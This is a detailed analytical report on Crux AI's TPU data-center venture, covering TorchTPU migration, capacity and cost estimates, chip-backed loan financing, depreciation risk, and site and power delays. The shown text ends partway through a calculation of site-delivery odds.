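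Most developers use PyTorch. In *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold*, Wheatley (2026) writes that Meta created PyTorch in 2016 and designed it for Nvidia's chips, and cites estimates that more than 85% of AI applications use it. Google's earlier ways of running PyTorch on TPUs had serious limits. PyTorch/XLA required every chip to run identical code, although real programs often give one process extra work such as logging. TorchAX translated PyTorch into JAX, adding a layer that could cause faults. TechInformed cites a Reuters report that many teams still had to do significant extra engineering.

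TorchTPU lets PyTorch treat a TPU as an ordinary device. Google described it in April 2026 and released the code on October 20. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) presents it as an open-source collaboration between Google and Meta. Developers can run a program one operation at a time to find mistakes, then have XLA compile it all for speed. A middle setting combines operations as they arrive. Google engineers Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) report in *TorchTPU* that this makes programs at least 50% faster than running operations one at a time.

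Amazon released a similar tool, TorchNeuron, for its Trainium chips in the same week. It also contributed code to PyTorch to make the framework less dependent on Nvidia. TorchTPU helps Crux AI win customers by making it easier to switch from Nvidia to Google, but it does little to keep them because such software can also make it easier to leave Google.

### Moving a model from GPUs

In the simplest case, a developer changes the device setting to "tpu" and the program runs. The developer must then check that the model gives the same answers as before, within small rounding differences. The program is often slow at first, and the developer must then find out why.

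The usual causes are the program's matrix sizes and its kernels. XLA compiles code for matrices of particular sizes, so a program whose inputs keep changing length may have to recompile repeatedly. Google was still working on this in April. Developers can pad requests to a few standard lengths, though this wastes some computation. Changing the width of the attention heads is harder because it usually requires retraining the model.

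Kernels are small programs that each carry out one operation at high speed. Many companies have written their own for Nvidia's chips. These don't run on TPUs, so someone has to rewrite them, usually in Pallas, Google's kernel language. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a model whose shapes suit the TPU grid takes weeks to tune, while one with awkward shapes needs new kernels just to match its GPU performance.

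Small changes to a kernel can greatly affect a chip's output. In one case, engineers shrank the blocks in which an attention kernel did its calculations, leaving room in the chip's fast memory to fetch the next data early. This raised a small Qwen model's output by 49% on the same hardware, from 64,900 to 96,300 tokens per second, so a customer without such engineers would have got about a third less output for the same rent.

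A failed move therefore tends to show up as low utilization. The standard measure for training is model FLOPs utilization, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own calculations. According to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026), Google reports up to 52% with TorchTPU on Qwen3-8B, a small model, and says it has validated the training software on up to 8,000 Ironwood chips. A customer that reached only 26% on similar work would need twice as many chips to finish in the same time, which would more than cancel a 30% discount on rent.

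Low utilization has other causes, including slow storage and a badly divided model. Goodput, the share of time in which the system makes useful progress, helps distinguish between them. If goodput is low, the chips are losing time to failures, restarts or missing data. If goodput is high but utilization is low, the chips are busy but used inefficiently, and the customer should look at shapes and kernels first.

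Crux AI would collect the same rent until the lease ended whether or not a customer's move to TPUs worked, so its revenue could look healthy for years after a move had gone wrong. Outsiders might notice sooner that the customer was renting GPUs for the same models or trying to sublet its TPUs. A useful sign for the wider market is how soon popular serving programs such as vLLM support new open models on TPUs, since they generally support them on Nvidia's chips on the day of release.

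Meta should find the move easier than most, because it created PyTorch and helped to build TorchTPU. Anthropic has already done most of the work of switching. In 2025 it committed to more than a million TPUs, buying about 400,000 and renting 600,000 through Google Cloud, according to SemiAnalysis. Crux AI can fill its first sites with such customers, but to reach a broad market it will need TorchTPU to work well for companies with much smaller engineering teams.

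### What 500 megawatts amounts to

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and the efficiency of available chips. Epoch AI's *Goodnight* (2026) covers a site under construction in Claude, Texas, that may belong to Google. Epoch AI projects that by the end of 2027 the site will have 1,006 megawatts of power for computers and the computing capacity of about 2 million H100s, at a capital cost of $38.1 billion. The H100 is an older Nvidia GPU that analysts use as a unit of computing capacity. Epoch AI counts one H100-equivalent as about 2 petaflops with 8-bit numbers.

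Scaled down to 500 megawatts, the estimate gives about 1 million H100-equivalents and $19 billion. Meta's proposed 375 megawatts would be about 750,000 H100-equivalents.

The computing figure is rough, mainly because it depends on the chips. Epoch AI assumes that Goodnight will use Nvidia's B300 and Rubin, and it marks Google's ownership as speculative. Goodnight's first building would provide about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while the last four would average about 2,200. At those rates, 500 megawatts would provide between 600,000 and 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

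TPUs could fall outside that range. An 8t does about 6.3 petaflops with 8-bit numbers, half its 4-bit speed, making it equivalent to 3.2 H100s. Matching a million H100s would take about 314,000 chips, or 33 full pods. To run on 500 megawatts, each chip could draw no more than 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the host computers and network. If each drew 2 kilowatts, 500 megawatts would power 250,000 chips, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s.

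The estimate also depends on what the 500 megawatts covers. Epoch AI counts only the power that reaches the computers, but Crux AI's partners have not said whether their figure includes cooling and electrical losses. If it does, and those add 20% to what the computers use, about 417 megawatts would be left for computing. The estimate would then fall to roughly 830,000 H100-equivalents and $16 billion.

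The cost per megawatt is steadier, at about $38 million for both the first building and the whole site. That is too much for construction alone, so it must also include the chips. It would not normally include electricity, staff or interest on loans.

Crux AI's reported total of $25 billion is $6 billion higher than the scaled estimate of $19 billion. Interest during construction, start-up costs and cash reserves could explain some of the gap, and the company may also be paying more for its chips than Epoch AI assumes. Its $16.8 billion contract with Google alone would equal almost 90% of the scaled estimate. Either that contract covers more than the first 500 megawatts, or Crux AI's computers will cost more per megawatt than Goodnight's. A breakdown of the contract by chip model and delivery date would show which is true.

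## Paying for the chips with equity and bank loans

Crux AI is buying its TPUs mostly with borrowed money. In mid-September 2026, Bloomberg reported that ten banks would lend the company $22 billion for the purchase. Five of them are Goldman Sachs, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation (SMBC), Barclays, BNP Paribas and Scotiabank, according to TMTPost's *多家银行向黑石集团与谷歌母公司Alphabet提供220亿美元与芯片相关的贷款*. The chips and Crux AI's customer contracts secure the loan. Some of the banks would also provide a $1 billion revolving credit line, which the company can draw, repay and draw again, and which companies typically use for everyday bills.

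These terms come from unnamed people, but they are better supported than the $25 billion total reported in May, for which Bloomberg had one source. Reuters confirmed the loan's terms with its own source (Antipov, 2026, *У GPU и TPU появилась новая функция. Теперь ими обеспечивают долги*). Blackstone, Alphabet and several of the banks had not publicly confirmed the details.

The ten banks have been bringing in other lenders, a process called syndication, because splitting the loan equally among themselves would leave each with $2.2 billion at risk in a company that has no revenue. TMTPost reported that Crux AI may later replace the loan with longer-term investment-grade bonds, which are bonds that rating agencies consider relatively unlikely to default. Many insurers and pension funds buy little else, so an investment-grade rating would give Crux AI access to far more lenders.

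On November 30, Bloomberg reported that Crux AI had asked its banks to raise the loan to as much as $29 billion and was inviting more banks to join. The extra money would buy more TPUs, according to Sina's *传黑石支持的Crux AI拟将芯片贷款增至290亿美元 以采购谷歌(GOOGL.US)TPU* (2026). Google's $16.8 billion contract implies a price of $33.6 million per megawatt, so the extra $7 billion would buy chips for about 200 more megawatts.

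The original $22 billion is already $5.2 billion more than that contract. Crux AI may be planning orders that it isn't yet bound to place, or it may need the difference for networking equipment and for interest during construction. A larger contract figure in Alphabet's next annual report would be evidence of further orders.

The loan's interest rate, maturity and repayment schedule are unpublished, as are the share of each chip's price that the banks will lend and the conditions that would put Crux AI in default. It is also unclear how much the company has drawn. The banks were still preparing the loan in September, and by late November press accounts described it as existing.

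### How far the equity stretches

Blackstone's $5 billion becomes a smaller share of the total as the debt grows. The first row of the table uses the total Bloomberg Law reported in May. The other two rows add the $5 billion to the loan, assuming that Crux AI borrows the full amount and Blackstone invests nothing more.

| | Equity | Debt | Equity as a share of the total | Debt per dollar of equity |
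|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reported in May | $5 billion | $20 billion | 20.0% | $4.00 |
| With the September loan | $5 billion | $22 billion | 18.5% | $4.40 |
| With the loan requested in November | $5 billion | $29 billion | 14.7% | $5.80 |

With the larger loan, the owners' equity would be wiped out if what the company has bought lost just under 15% of its value, whereas on the May figures it would take a 20% loss. To keep equity at 20%, Blackstone would have to add $2.25 billion, and the banks could require that before lending more.

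Blackstone has other uses for the money. Chang reported in October that Anthropic was offering Blackstone a return of more than 10% to help finance $60 billion of TPUs (*Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return*, 2026). Crux AI's owners bear more risk than a lender, so they should expect to earn more. Even a 10% return on $5 billion would be $500 million a year, and Crux AI has to pay its running costs and its banks before it can pay Blackstone anything.

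### How a chip-backed loan works

A neocloud usually borrows through a subsidiary that only owns the chips and holds the customer contracts. If the parent company fails, its other creditors have no direct claim on the chips. The lenders take a security interest in the chips, the contracts, the subsidiary's bank accounts and often its shares, meaning they can seize these assets after a default. Press accounts name only Crux AI as the borrower, so it is unclear whether it has set up such a subsidiary.

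The borrower draws the money in stages as the chips arrive and pays a small fee on the part it hasn't used. If Google delivers $1 billion of TPUs and the banks have agreed to lend 80% of the cost, the banks pay $800 million and the owners pay $200 million. Lenders can also hold some money back until the equipment is working. CoreWeave, the GPU neocloud, raised an $8.5 billion loan in March 2026 but could borrow only $7.5 billion at first, according to Capital Brief's *CoreWeave closes USD8.5b GPU-backed loan to expand cloud capacity*. The rest becomes available "as underlying assets reach stabilisation", which roughly means once they are running and earning as planned.

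Interest starts accruing when the loan is first drawn, often months before any rent comes in. At an assumed 7%, a fully drawn loan of $22 billion costs $128 million a month in interest. If all the chips sat idle for six months because their buildings had no power, Crux AI would owe about $770 million in interest while collecting no rent. Borrowers often arrange for the loan to cover interest during construction, but a long delay can use up that allowance.

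Once customers start paying, their rent goes into an account that the lenders control. The loan agreement fixes the order in which the money leaves it, known as the waterfall:

1. Electricity, building rent, staff and taxes.
2. Interest and fees on the loan.
3. Scheduled repayments.
4. Deposits into a reserve, which often holds several months of debt service (interest and repayments).
5. Payments to the owners.

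The company pays its running costs before the banks because the chips bring in no revenue without electricity. The owners get what is left, which in a bad year may be nothing, even though the company is paying its debts on time.

Lenders also test the borrower's finances regularly. One common test is the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash left after running costs divided by the interest and principal due. A company with $130 left for every $100 due has a ratio of 1.3. The company might be barred from paying its owners if the ratio fell below 1.2, and be in default if it fell below 1.0. Another test, the loan-to-value ratio, compares the debt with the estimated value of the chips. If the ratio rises too high, the owners have to repay part of the loan early or put in more cash. Crux AI would want to avoid a strict version of this test, because a better chip from Google could lower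 the value of its existing chips enough to breach the limit, even if every customer was paying in full.

After a default, the lenders can demand the whole loan back at once, keep all the customer's rent and bring in another company to run the data center. They can also sell the chips, but usually only as a last resort, because a customer who is still paying is generally worth more than used hardware. To keep the rent coming, the lenders need the landlord to let them into the building and the customer to accept the new operator, so they normally get both to agree before lending.

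Lenders are in a much worse position if the default happened because a large customer stopped paying. They then have idle chips and a contract that the customer can't or won't honor. This is most likely when demand for computing has fallen generally, which is also when used chips are hardest to sell, so the banks' two forms of security tend to lose value together.

### What the debt costs each year

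CoreWeave's borrowing gives a rough idea of the interest rate Crux AI might pay. On November 30, CoreWeave was marketing a $4.3 billion loan at 3.25 percentage points over a benchmark rate, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026). If the benchmark were 3.75%, for example, CoreWeave would pay 7%. Crux AI could pay more because it is new, or less because of its owners.

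At 7%, repaying $22 billion in five equal annual payments would cost about $5.4 billion a year. In the first year, $1.5 billion of that would be interest and $3.8 billion would reduce the debt. By the fifth year, almost all of the payment would reduce the debt. Total interest would come to $4.8 billion.

Crux AI could instead repay half the loan over the five years and the other $11 billion at the end, in a balloon payment. This would lower the annual cost to about $3.5 billion, but the company would pay $1.4 billion more in interest because it would owe more for longer. If the loan grew to $29 billion on the same terms, the annual cost would be $7.1 billion with equal payments, or $4.6 billion with a balloon payment of $14.5 billion.

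Neither the loan's length nor its exact interest rate has been published, but the length would be more useful to an outsider because it affects the annual payments more. A change of one percentage point in the rate changes the equal annual payments on $22 billion by only about $140 million. Shortening the loan from five years to four raises them by $1.1 billion, to $6.5 billion.

Crux AI would probably have to borrow again to make an $11 billion balloon payment, since few companies would expect to pay that much from savings. The collateral would be chips that were by then five years old. New lenders would want to know how much those chips could still earn and whether any customer had signed up to rent them.

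### How fast the chips lose value

The next table compares the debt with the value of the chips, in billions of dollars. The values are based on the assumption that Crux AI spends the full $27 billion of equity and debt on equipment at the start. This overstates how well the lenders are protected, because some of the money will go on other things. In one case, the equipment loses the same amount of value each year and is worthless after six years. In the other, it loses 30% of its remaining value each year.

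| End of year | Debt with equal payments | Debt with half left to the end | Value, equal losses over six years | Value, falling 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| 1 | 18.2 | 20.1 | 22.5 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 13.2 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 13.5 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

With equal payments, the banks are reasonably safe in both cases. The debt exceeds the value of the chips only in years 2 and 3 of the faster decline, and by less than $1 billion. If half the loan is due at the end, the chips are worth $2.4 billion less than the debt after three years, even in the slower decline. After five years, the gap is $6.5 billion in both cases. The chips would have to be worth 41% of what Crux AI paid for them at that point to cover the final payment.

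Investors and AI companies disagree about which of these declines is more realistic. Companies choose a useful life for their equipment and spread its cost over that period, so a longer life means higher reported profits. Spread over six years, $27 billion is an expense of $4.5 billion a year, compared with $9 billion a year over three. In January 2025 Amazon, one of the largest buyers, cut the useful life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI. The same month Meta, another of the largest buyers, lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half years.

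In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of inflating their profits this way. He argued that AI chips are on a product cycle of two to three years, and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, replied that the company's Nvidia A100s, a model from 2020, were all booked. He said that when a contract for some H100s ended, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, said the same month that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully in use.

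Intrator's example is better evidence than an accounting assumption because a customer paid the price. But it comes from a shortage, when customers take whatever they can get. Burry's product cycle doesn't settle the question either, since a chip can keep earning rent long after a better one appears. It is worth keeping as long as its rent exceeds the cost of its electricity, space and upkeep. Google's old TPUs are fully used, which shows that they still work and are useful, but not what an outside customer would pay for them.

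Google's release schedule is a particular problem for Crux AI's lenders. Google says the TPU 8t can do 2.7 times as much training per dollar as Ironwood. If it did so in ordinary work, and customers could get as many 8t chips as they wanted, an owner of Ironwood chips would have to cut the price by 63% to match it. Google also claims up to 80% more inference per dollar for the TPU 8i, which would require a 44% cut under the same conditions. These are upper limits based on Google's best cases, and the shortage has so far prevented customers from switching freely.

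The 8tx and 8i Max reuse the silicon of the 8t and 8i, so the four TPU systems of 2026 aren't four generations. A ninth generation with a similar improvement would matter much more, especially if it arrived before Crux AI had repaid most of its debt.

A long customer contract would protect the banks from falling prices until it ended. A customer with a five-year contract at a fixed rent would owe the same amount in the fifth year, whatever chips Google was selling by then. The banks should therefore worry most about chips without a contract and any debt that remains when the contracts end.

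### Who could use repossessed TPUs

Seized TPUs are much harder for a bank to resell than Nvidia GPUs, which it can offer to hundreds of companies that already run the same hardware and software. TPUs come in racks built around Google's network and optical switches, so a buyer can't put a few of them into ordinary servers. The buyer would also need Google's compiler and drivers, spare parts, and engineers who know the system.

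The most practical solution would be to leave the chips where they are and find another customer or operator. Anthropic and Meta both know how to use TPUs at this scale. Google says it has nearly 100 TPU customers, but most are probably too small to take over hundreds of megawatts.

If Crux AI defaulted, Google would be the obvious buyer for its TPUs. Google is short of computing capacity and could use them immediately, so the banks might recover much of what they lent if the default happened now. But the most likely cause of a default is a slump in demand, which would leave Google with spare chips of its own. As the main bidder, it could then offer very little.

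GPU lenders also have better price information. Nvidia's chips have an active rental market, and in September exchanges began preparing futures on the cost of renting H100s and B200s, Antipov reported. These contracts fix a price in advance, so lenders could use them to protect themselves against falling rents. Antipov mentions no such contracts for TPUs. Crux AI's banks could use GPU futures instead, but TPU and GPU rents might not move together, particularly if a problem affected only Google's chips.

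Crux AI would want Google to promise continued support and a buyback price for the chips. These promises would also protect Crux AI's banks if both passed to whoever ended up owning the chips. Support would cost Google little. A buyback price would be worth far more to the banks than support, because Google would then bear the risk of a collapse in TPU prices.

### The TPU loans for Anthropic

Anthropic has used a different structure to finance TPUs. In May 2026, the investment managers Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a special-purpose vehicle, a company created for one transaction. The vehicle would buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic, keeping the loan off Anthropic's balance sheet, according to The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026).

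The partners announced the $35 billion deal in June, for more than one gigawatt of capacity. Apollo (2026) described it as the first part of a platform intended to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028 for AI labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. The third partner is Broadcom, which designs TPUs with Google and sells the chips in this deal.

Broadcom also guaranteed the lenders up to $29 billion, or 83% of the $35 billion, according to a Broadcom filing cited by Reuters in *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (KSL). If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips turned out to be worth little, Broadcom would bear much of the loss. *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, by Campbell and Pau, called the guarantee a risky way to win sales.

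A larger deal followed on October 26, when Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for Anthropic's chips and networking equipment. This appears to be the package that Chang had reported a week earlier at $60 billion, for about 1.5 gigawatts of TPUs. About $43.5 billion, or 69%, is senior debt, which is repaid first. Blackstone will provide the committed part of the second-lien debt, which is repaid after the senior debt. Broadcom has promised to cover some of the loss if the chips are worth less than expected, an arrangement called "residual value support".

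In that deal, 31% of the financing would absorb losses before the senior lenders did, and the lenders also have Broadcom's support. For Crux AI's banks, the share would be 18.5%, or 14.7% if they agreed to the larger loan without more equity. The banks also depend on Crux AI to run the data centers and find customers, whereas Anthropic's lenders have a customer from the start. But Crux AI can rent to several companies, which would leave its banks less exposed to any one customer's failure. That advantage will be small if Meta takes three-quarters of the first 500 megawatts.

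### CoreWeave's loans

Blackstone has been lending against AI chips since at least 2023, when it took part in a $2.3 billion loan to CoreWeave secured by Nvidia H100 systems, Antipov reported. CoreWeave called its $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 the largest chip-backed deal of its kind. Six months later, Crux AI's banks agreed to lend more than two and a half times that amount.

The March loan has an investment-grade rating, even though CoreWeave carries a lot of debt. The loan is secured partly by contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). The lenders are relying largely on Meta's ability to pay. CoreWeave's latest loan, for $4.3 billion, is also tied to a Meta contract.

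CoreWeave's contracts were worth at least $2.20 for every dollar of the March loan. At the same ratio, Crux AI would need about $49 billion of contracts to support $22 billion of debt, and about $65 billion to support $29 billion. These figures are rough because contracts also have to cover electricity and other running costs, which vary by deal. Faisal reported that Meta's proposed lease would be worth tens of billions of dollars, so it could supply a large part of the total if the companies sign it.

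CoreWeave's borrowing shows that banks will lend repeatedly against chips and a strong customer's promise to pay. It's not yet clear what will happen when the first large contracts end and the chips are old. Sina reported that investors already doubt whether CoreWeave and Nebius can carry their debts.

### Whether anyone has guaranteed Crux AI's debt

No published report mentions a backstop for Crux AI, but Google is the most likely company to provide one. Quartz's *Google is backstopping a $15 billion loan* (2026) reports that Google was backing a loan of that size in July, and the $98.5 billion of guarantees and backstops in Alphabet's third-quarter report could include one for Crux AI.

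A Google guarantee of Crux AI's loans would lower the venture's interest costs and let it buy more TPUs. But a full guarantee would return to Google much of the risk that the venture was reportedly meant to move elsewhere. A promise limited to the value of the chips, like Broadcom's, would be a natural compromise. Google knows better than any bank what old TPUs are worth, and it can influence that value through its prices and release dates.

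Outsiders may be able to work out whether a guarantee exists. If Crux AI's debt received an investment-grade rating before the company had signed a large customer, the rating agency would probably be relying on someone else's promise to pay. A rating that came after Meta signed would be weaker evidence of a guarantee, because Meta's rent could justify it without Google's backing. Alphabet's annual report may also include more detail about its dealings with Crux AI.

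### The lenders' case and the warnings

The banks have a plausible case for lending. Demand for computing exceeds supply, and Crux AI has a supplier that knows the chips better than anyone. Large customers sign multiyear contracts, and if the company steadily repays its loan while those contracts run, the resale value of the chips may never matter. Banks that sell part of the loan, or are repaid through a bond issue, also bear the risk for only a short time.

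The last point helps the banks more than the financial system, since someone else then holds the debt. In its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the largest AI companies, mostly as debt. It warned that losses on this lending could make a fall in AI share prices more dangerous. Antipov reported that by September 2026 the rating agency S&P Global had warned that six companies alone, including Alphabet and Meta, could spend more than $7 trillion between 2025 and 2030.

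Moody's, another rating agency, considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk from its guarantees would grow if it backed several such deals in a short period, KSL reported. The two Anthropic deals came less than five months apart. The same reasoning applies to Google, because lenders to many projects may all be counting on Alphabet and would all need its money at once if demand for AI computing fell.

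Investors have also become nervous about circular financing, in which a chipmaker invests in a company that then buys its chips. Sina names Nvidia and Alphabet as examples. Crux AI partly fits this pattern, but most of its money comes from Blackstone's funds and the banks. The sales are therefore not just Google's own money coming back to it, unless Google has guaranteed the loan. The greater danger is that easy credit makes demand for TPUs look stronger than customers' own spending would justify.

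These warnings are about the whole industry and don't show that Crux AI's loan is bad. If the loan is repaid in equal installments over five years, and customers like Meta are under contract for the same period, the banks could lose money only if a very strong company stopped paying. If a large part of the loan is due at the end, or many of the chips still have no customers, the banks would be betting on the price of old TPUs around 2032. Their response to the November request will be an early sign of how they see the loan. If they asked Blackstone for more equity or Google for a guarantee before lending the extra $7 billion, that would show they doubt the chips and contracts as security.

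## Finding sites and power for 500 megawatts

Crux AI can't earn anything from its TPUs until it has buildings with enough electricity to run them. Five hundred megawatts would supply about 500,000 American homes, by the rule of thumb in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*. A project of that size can take years to prepare, and Crux AI had only 19 months between its announcement and the end of 2027, so it has to rely largely on sites that other developers have already started. Some of those sites had run into trouble by September 2026.

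### From a piece of land to a working data center

A developer first buys a site, or pays for an option to buy it later, and then asks the local utility for a grid connection. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load, and works out what it would have to build.

Developers have asked for far more power than the grids can supply. In Texas, requests for large connections had reached an estimated 474 gigawatts by August (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The state's record demand is about 85 gigawatts. Many of these projects exist only on paper. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, from SemiAnalysis (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), classes 311 gigawatts of the Texas requests as phantom demand. The grid operator still has to sort through the phantom requests,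 which delays the serious projects.

Some developers avoid the wait by building their own power plants, which usually run on natural gas. They then have to wait for air permits and for turbines, which can take several years to arrive, and they may also need a new pipeline. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe these problems at a New Mexico campus that Oracle is developing with STACK Infrastructure. The state received applications for two gas-fired systems in November 2025, and moved its target for a decision from April to July 2026 after about 7,155 public comments. Oracle switched to fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it and emit much less pollution. But the fuel cells needed the same pipeline as the turbines, and state officials had refused to let it cross public land. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis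 expects delivery in 2029.

The site also needs transformers and switchgear. Power arrives at a much higher voltage than computers can use, so transformers lower it in stages. Switchgear is the set of switches and circuit breakers that directs the power and cuts it off if something fails. Buyers wait almost a year for transformers, according to a McKinsey report cited in Bloomberg's September article on the venture, which The Star carried. Switchgear and skilled workers are also scarce.

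Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to Sightline Climate, the research firm behind Axios' report. The shell can go up quickly, but the wiring and cooling inside often take longer. The developer tests everything under load before the customer moves in. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to build the first 50 megawatts of a data center for the neocloud Nebius in four months. Suppliers delivered late, and installation and testing took longer than planned. SemiAnalysis estimates that DataOne finished in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months, which is still very fast for the industry.

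Knuhtsen and colleagues note that the whole process, from land purchase to delivery, can take more than four years. If construction takes at most 18 months of that, the earlier steps take at least two and a half years. Getting power, from the grid or from a new plant, is now the biggest cause of delay. Sightline found that developers who had secured power and equipment contracts early were bringing capacity online quickly.

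A site where construction began in December 2026 would typically open between December 2027 and June 2028. Nearly everything Crux AI opens in 2027 must therefore already be under construction or be an existing building it can convert.

### The setbacks reported in September

Bloomberg reported three problems, citing unnamed people familiar with the venture. Google had scrapped a plan for Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's Texas complex, to build sites in Cheyenne, Wyoming. Another site lacked the right transformers. Texas had frozen new data center projects, disrupting other plans.

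Benjamin Treynor Sloss, the company's chief executive, replied that the 500-megawatt target for 2027 remained on track. In the statement, quoted in *Google And Blackstone JV Faces Delays On Data Center Projects* (Oladimeji, 2026), he said that sites commonly progress at different rates and the company had planned for this with a "diversified set of options". The venture had mapped 29 potential sites. He also said it was looking at a broader pool because demand for its computing capacity was higher than expected.

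Some of the search seemed urgent. One of Bloomberg's sources said Google had recently asked executives at neoclouds it works with to help find sites. Blackstone had turned to consultants and allies. A company planning to grow to 2 gigawatts would seek such help even if its first sites were going well, so the search alone doesn't show that the 2027 target is in danger.

Bloomberg didn't name the site with the transformer problem, and what happened to it is still unclear in December. Transformers are built for particular voltages and loads, so a developer can't install just any that are available. If Crux AI had ordered replacements in September 2026 and waited 11 months, they would have arrived in August 2027, leaving about four months for installation and testing. Switching to another site would make more sense if one already had the equipment in place.

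### Cheyenne after Crusoe

Crusoe and the energy company Tallgrass began the Wyoming project, called Project Jade, in July 2025. They planned 1.8 gigawatts, with room to expand to 10. Crusoe paused work in June 2026 at its customer's request, according to Oladimeji. *Crusoe claimed it “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data center* (Collins, 2026) identifies Google as the company that pressed for the pause. In July, Google acknowledged that it was behind the project, which by then had been renamed Project Tembo and had a planned capacity of 2.7 gigawatts (ServerNews, *Google призналась, что стоит за проектом гигаваттного ИИ ЦОД в Вайоминге*, 2026).

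Bloomberg's sources said Google took over because it had lost confidence in Crusoe's ability to deliver, and that Google was reapplying for permits. Local officials told residents the project would shrink.

Crusoe described the change very differently on November 6, when it announced that Google had acquired the site. It said the sale completed its work on site selection, government approvals and a power strategy. If Bloomberg was right about the new permit applications, Crusoe's approvals were not enough for the project Google wanted to build. Even if Google lost some confidence in Crusoe, it still employs the company to develop a campus near Amarillo, Texas.

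The day before Crusoe's announcement, Google announced a $17 billion investment in what it called "our first data center in Wyoming" (Walter, 2026, *Investing in Wyoming’s infrastructure, energy and workforce*). The data center is almost certainly the former Crusoe project, since both are in southeast Wyoming and both involve Tallgrass, fuel cells and carbon capture.

Crux AI has no announced role in the Wyoming project. Telecompaper's *Google plans first data centre in Wyoming with carbon capture system* lists Google's partners as Tallgrass, Black Hills Energy, American Electric Power and Related Digital. Crusoe's statement doesn't mention Crux AI either. Google could still rent some of the space to Crux AI or install chips there for it, but outsiders have no reason to count any of the project's capacity toward the 500 megawatts.

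Having power ready in 2027 also looks difficult, because American Electric Power has yet to build the 702-megawatt fuel cell plant that will serve the site. MATR's *Google Commits $17 Billion to Wyoming Data Center Expansion* (2026) gives 702 megawatts as the size of the data center, but Telecompaper gives it as the power plant's capacity. Crusoe's plan also included grid power and gas turbines, so the data center could be larger or smaller than 702 megawatts.

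In Wyoming, Google has taken on a project that might have served the venture, and Crux AI has to find that capacity somewhere else.

### The Texas freeze

Texas Governor Greg Abbott stopped approvals of new data center connections on August 3, 2026 (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). He ordered state regulators and the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to audit the tax breaks, power and water use, and neighborhood effects of every data center waiting to connect.

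Developers could still get around that order by generating their own power, until Abbott told the state's environmental agency on September 21 to stop issuing permits to data center projects. According to *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision* (Stan, 2026), this could delay Chevron's final decision to invest in a 2.67-gigawatt gas plant it is developing for a Microsoft data center into 2027. In October, campaigners found that an automated system was still approving some construction permits. The agency suspended 17 approvals and switched to paper applications.

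Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted that he would lift the freeze after the vote. The agency was issuing permits again by November 16, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026). Abbott's office had told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect nearby communities.

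The pause on grid connections still appears to be in force. Abbott imposed it for the length of the audit, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), and the audit isn't finished. ERCOT had replies from 433 of 465 projects in early November. It plans to publish its findings on December 10, and regulators will discuss them on December 17.

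The state may also stop issuing permits again. Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19, 2027, campaigned for a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes stronger protections for residents. She can replace Abbott's directives that day, so developers who need a permit can be sure of only about nine weeks, from mid-November to her inauguration. Laws passed in the spring session would generally not take effect until September 1. If she imposed a moratorium in January and kept it until then, it would cover most of the time Crux AI has left to meet its target.

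Crux AI hasn't said which of its sites are in Texas or which approvals they still need. Any site that had its connection and all its permits before August could have kept building throughout, but one still waiting for its connection has lost four months and could lose more if regulators want changes after the audit.

Texas may also become more expensive. Large data centers can get a 20-year exemption from the state's sales tax, but 23 senators from both parties back a bill to repeal the exemption. Google's contract implies a hardware price of $33.6 million per megawatt. At that price, the state's 6.25% tax on hardware for a 100-megawatt site would be $210 million.

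### How many sites it takes

Bloomberg's sources said executives involved with the venture accept that data center projects now have a 50% chance of being delivered on time, down from 90% three years ago. At those odds, a company needs many more sites than it intends to use.

Suppose each site provides 100 megawatts and has a 50% chance of being ready on time, regardless of whether the others are. Crux AI needs five sites on time to reach 500 megawatts. Its chance of getting them is 23% if it starts with seven sites, 62% with ten, and 91% with fourteen. At the old odds of 90% per site, starting with seven would have given it a 97% chance.

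Sites don't succeed or fail independently if a statewide freeze can stop many of them at once. Suppose half the sites are in Texas, and there is a one-in-three chance of a freeze that makes every Texas site late. Suppose also that without a freeze, each Texas site has a 75% chance of being on time. Its overall chance is then two-thirds of 75%, or 50%, the same as before.

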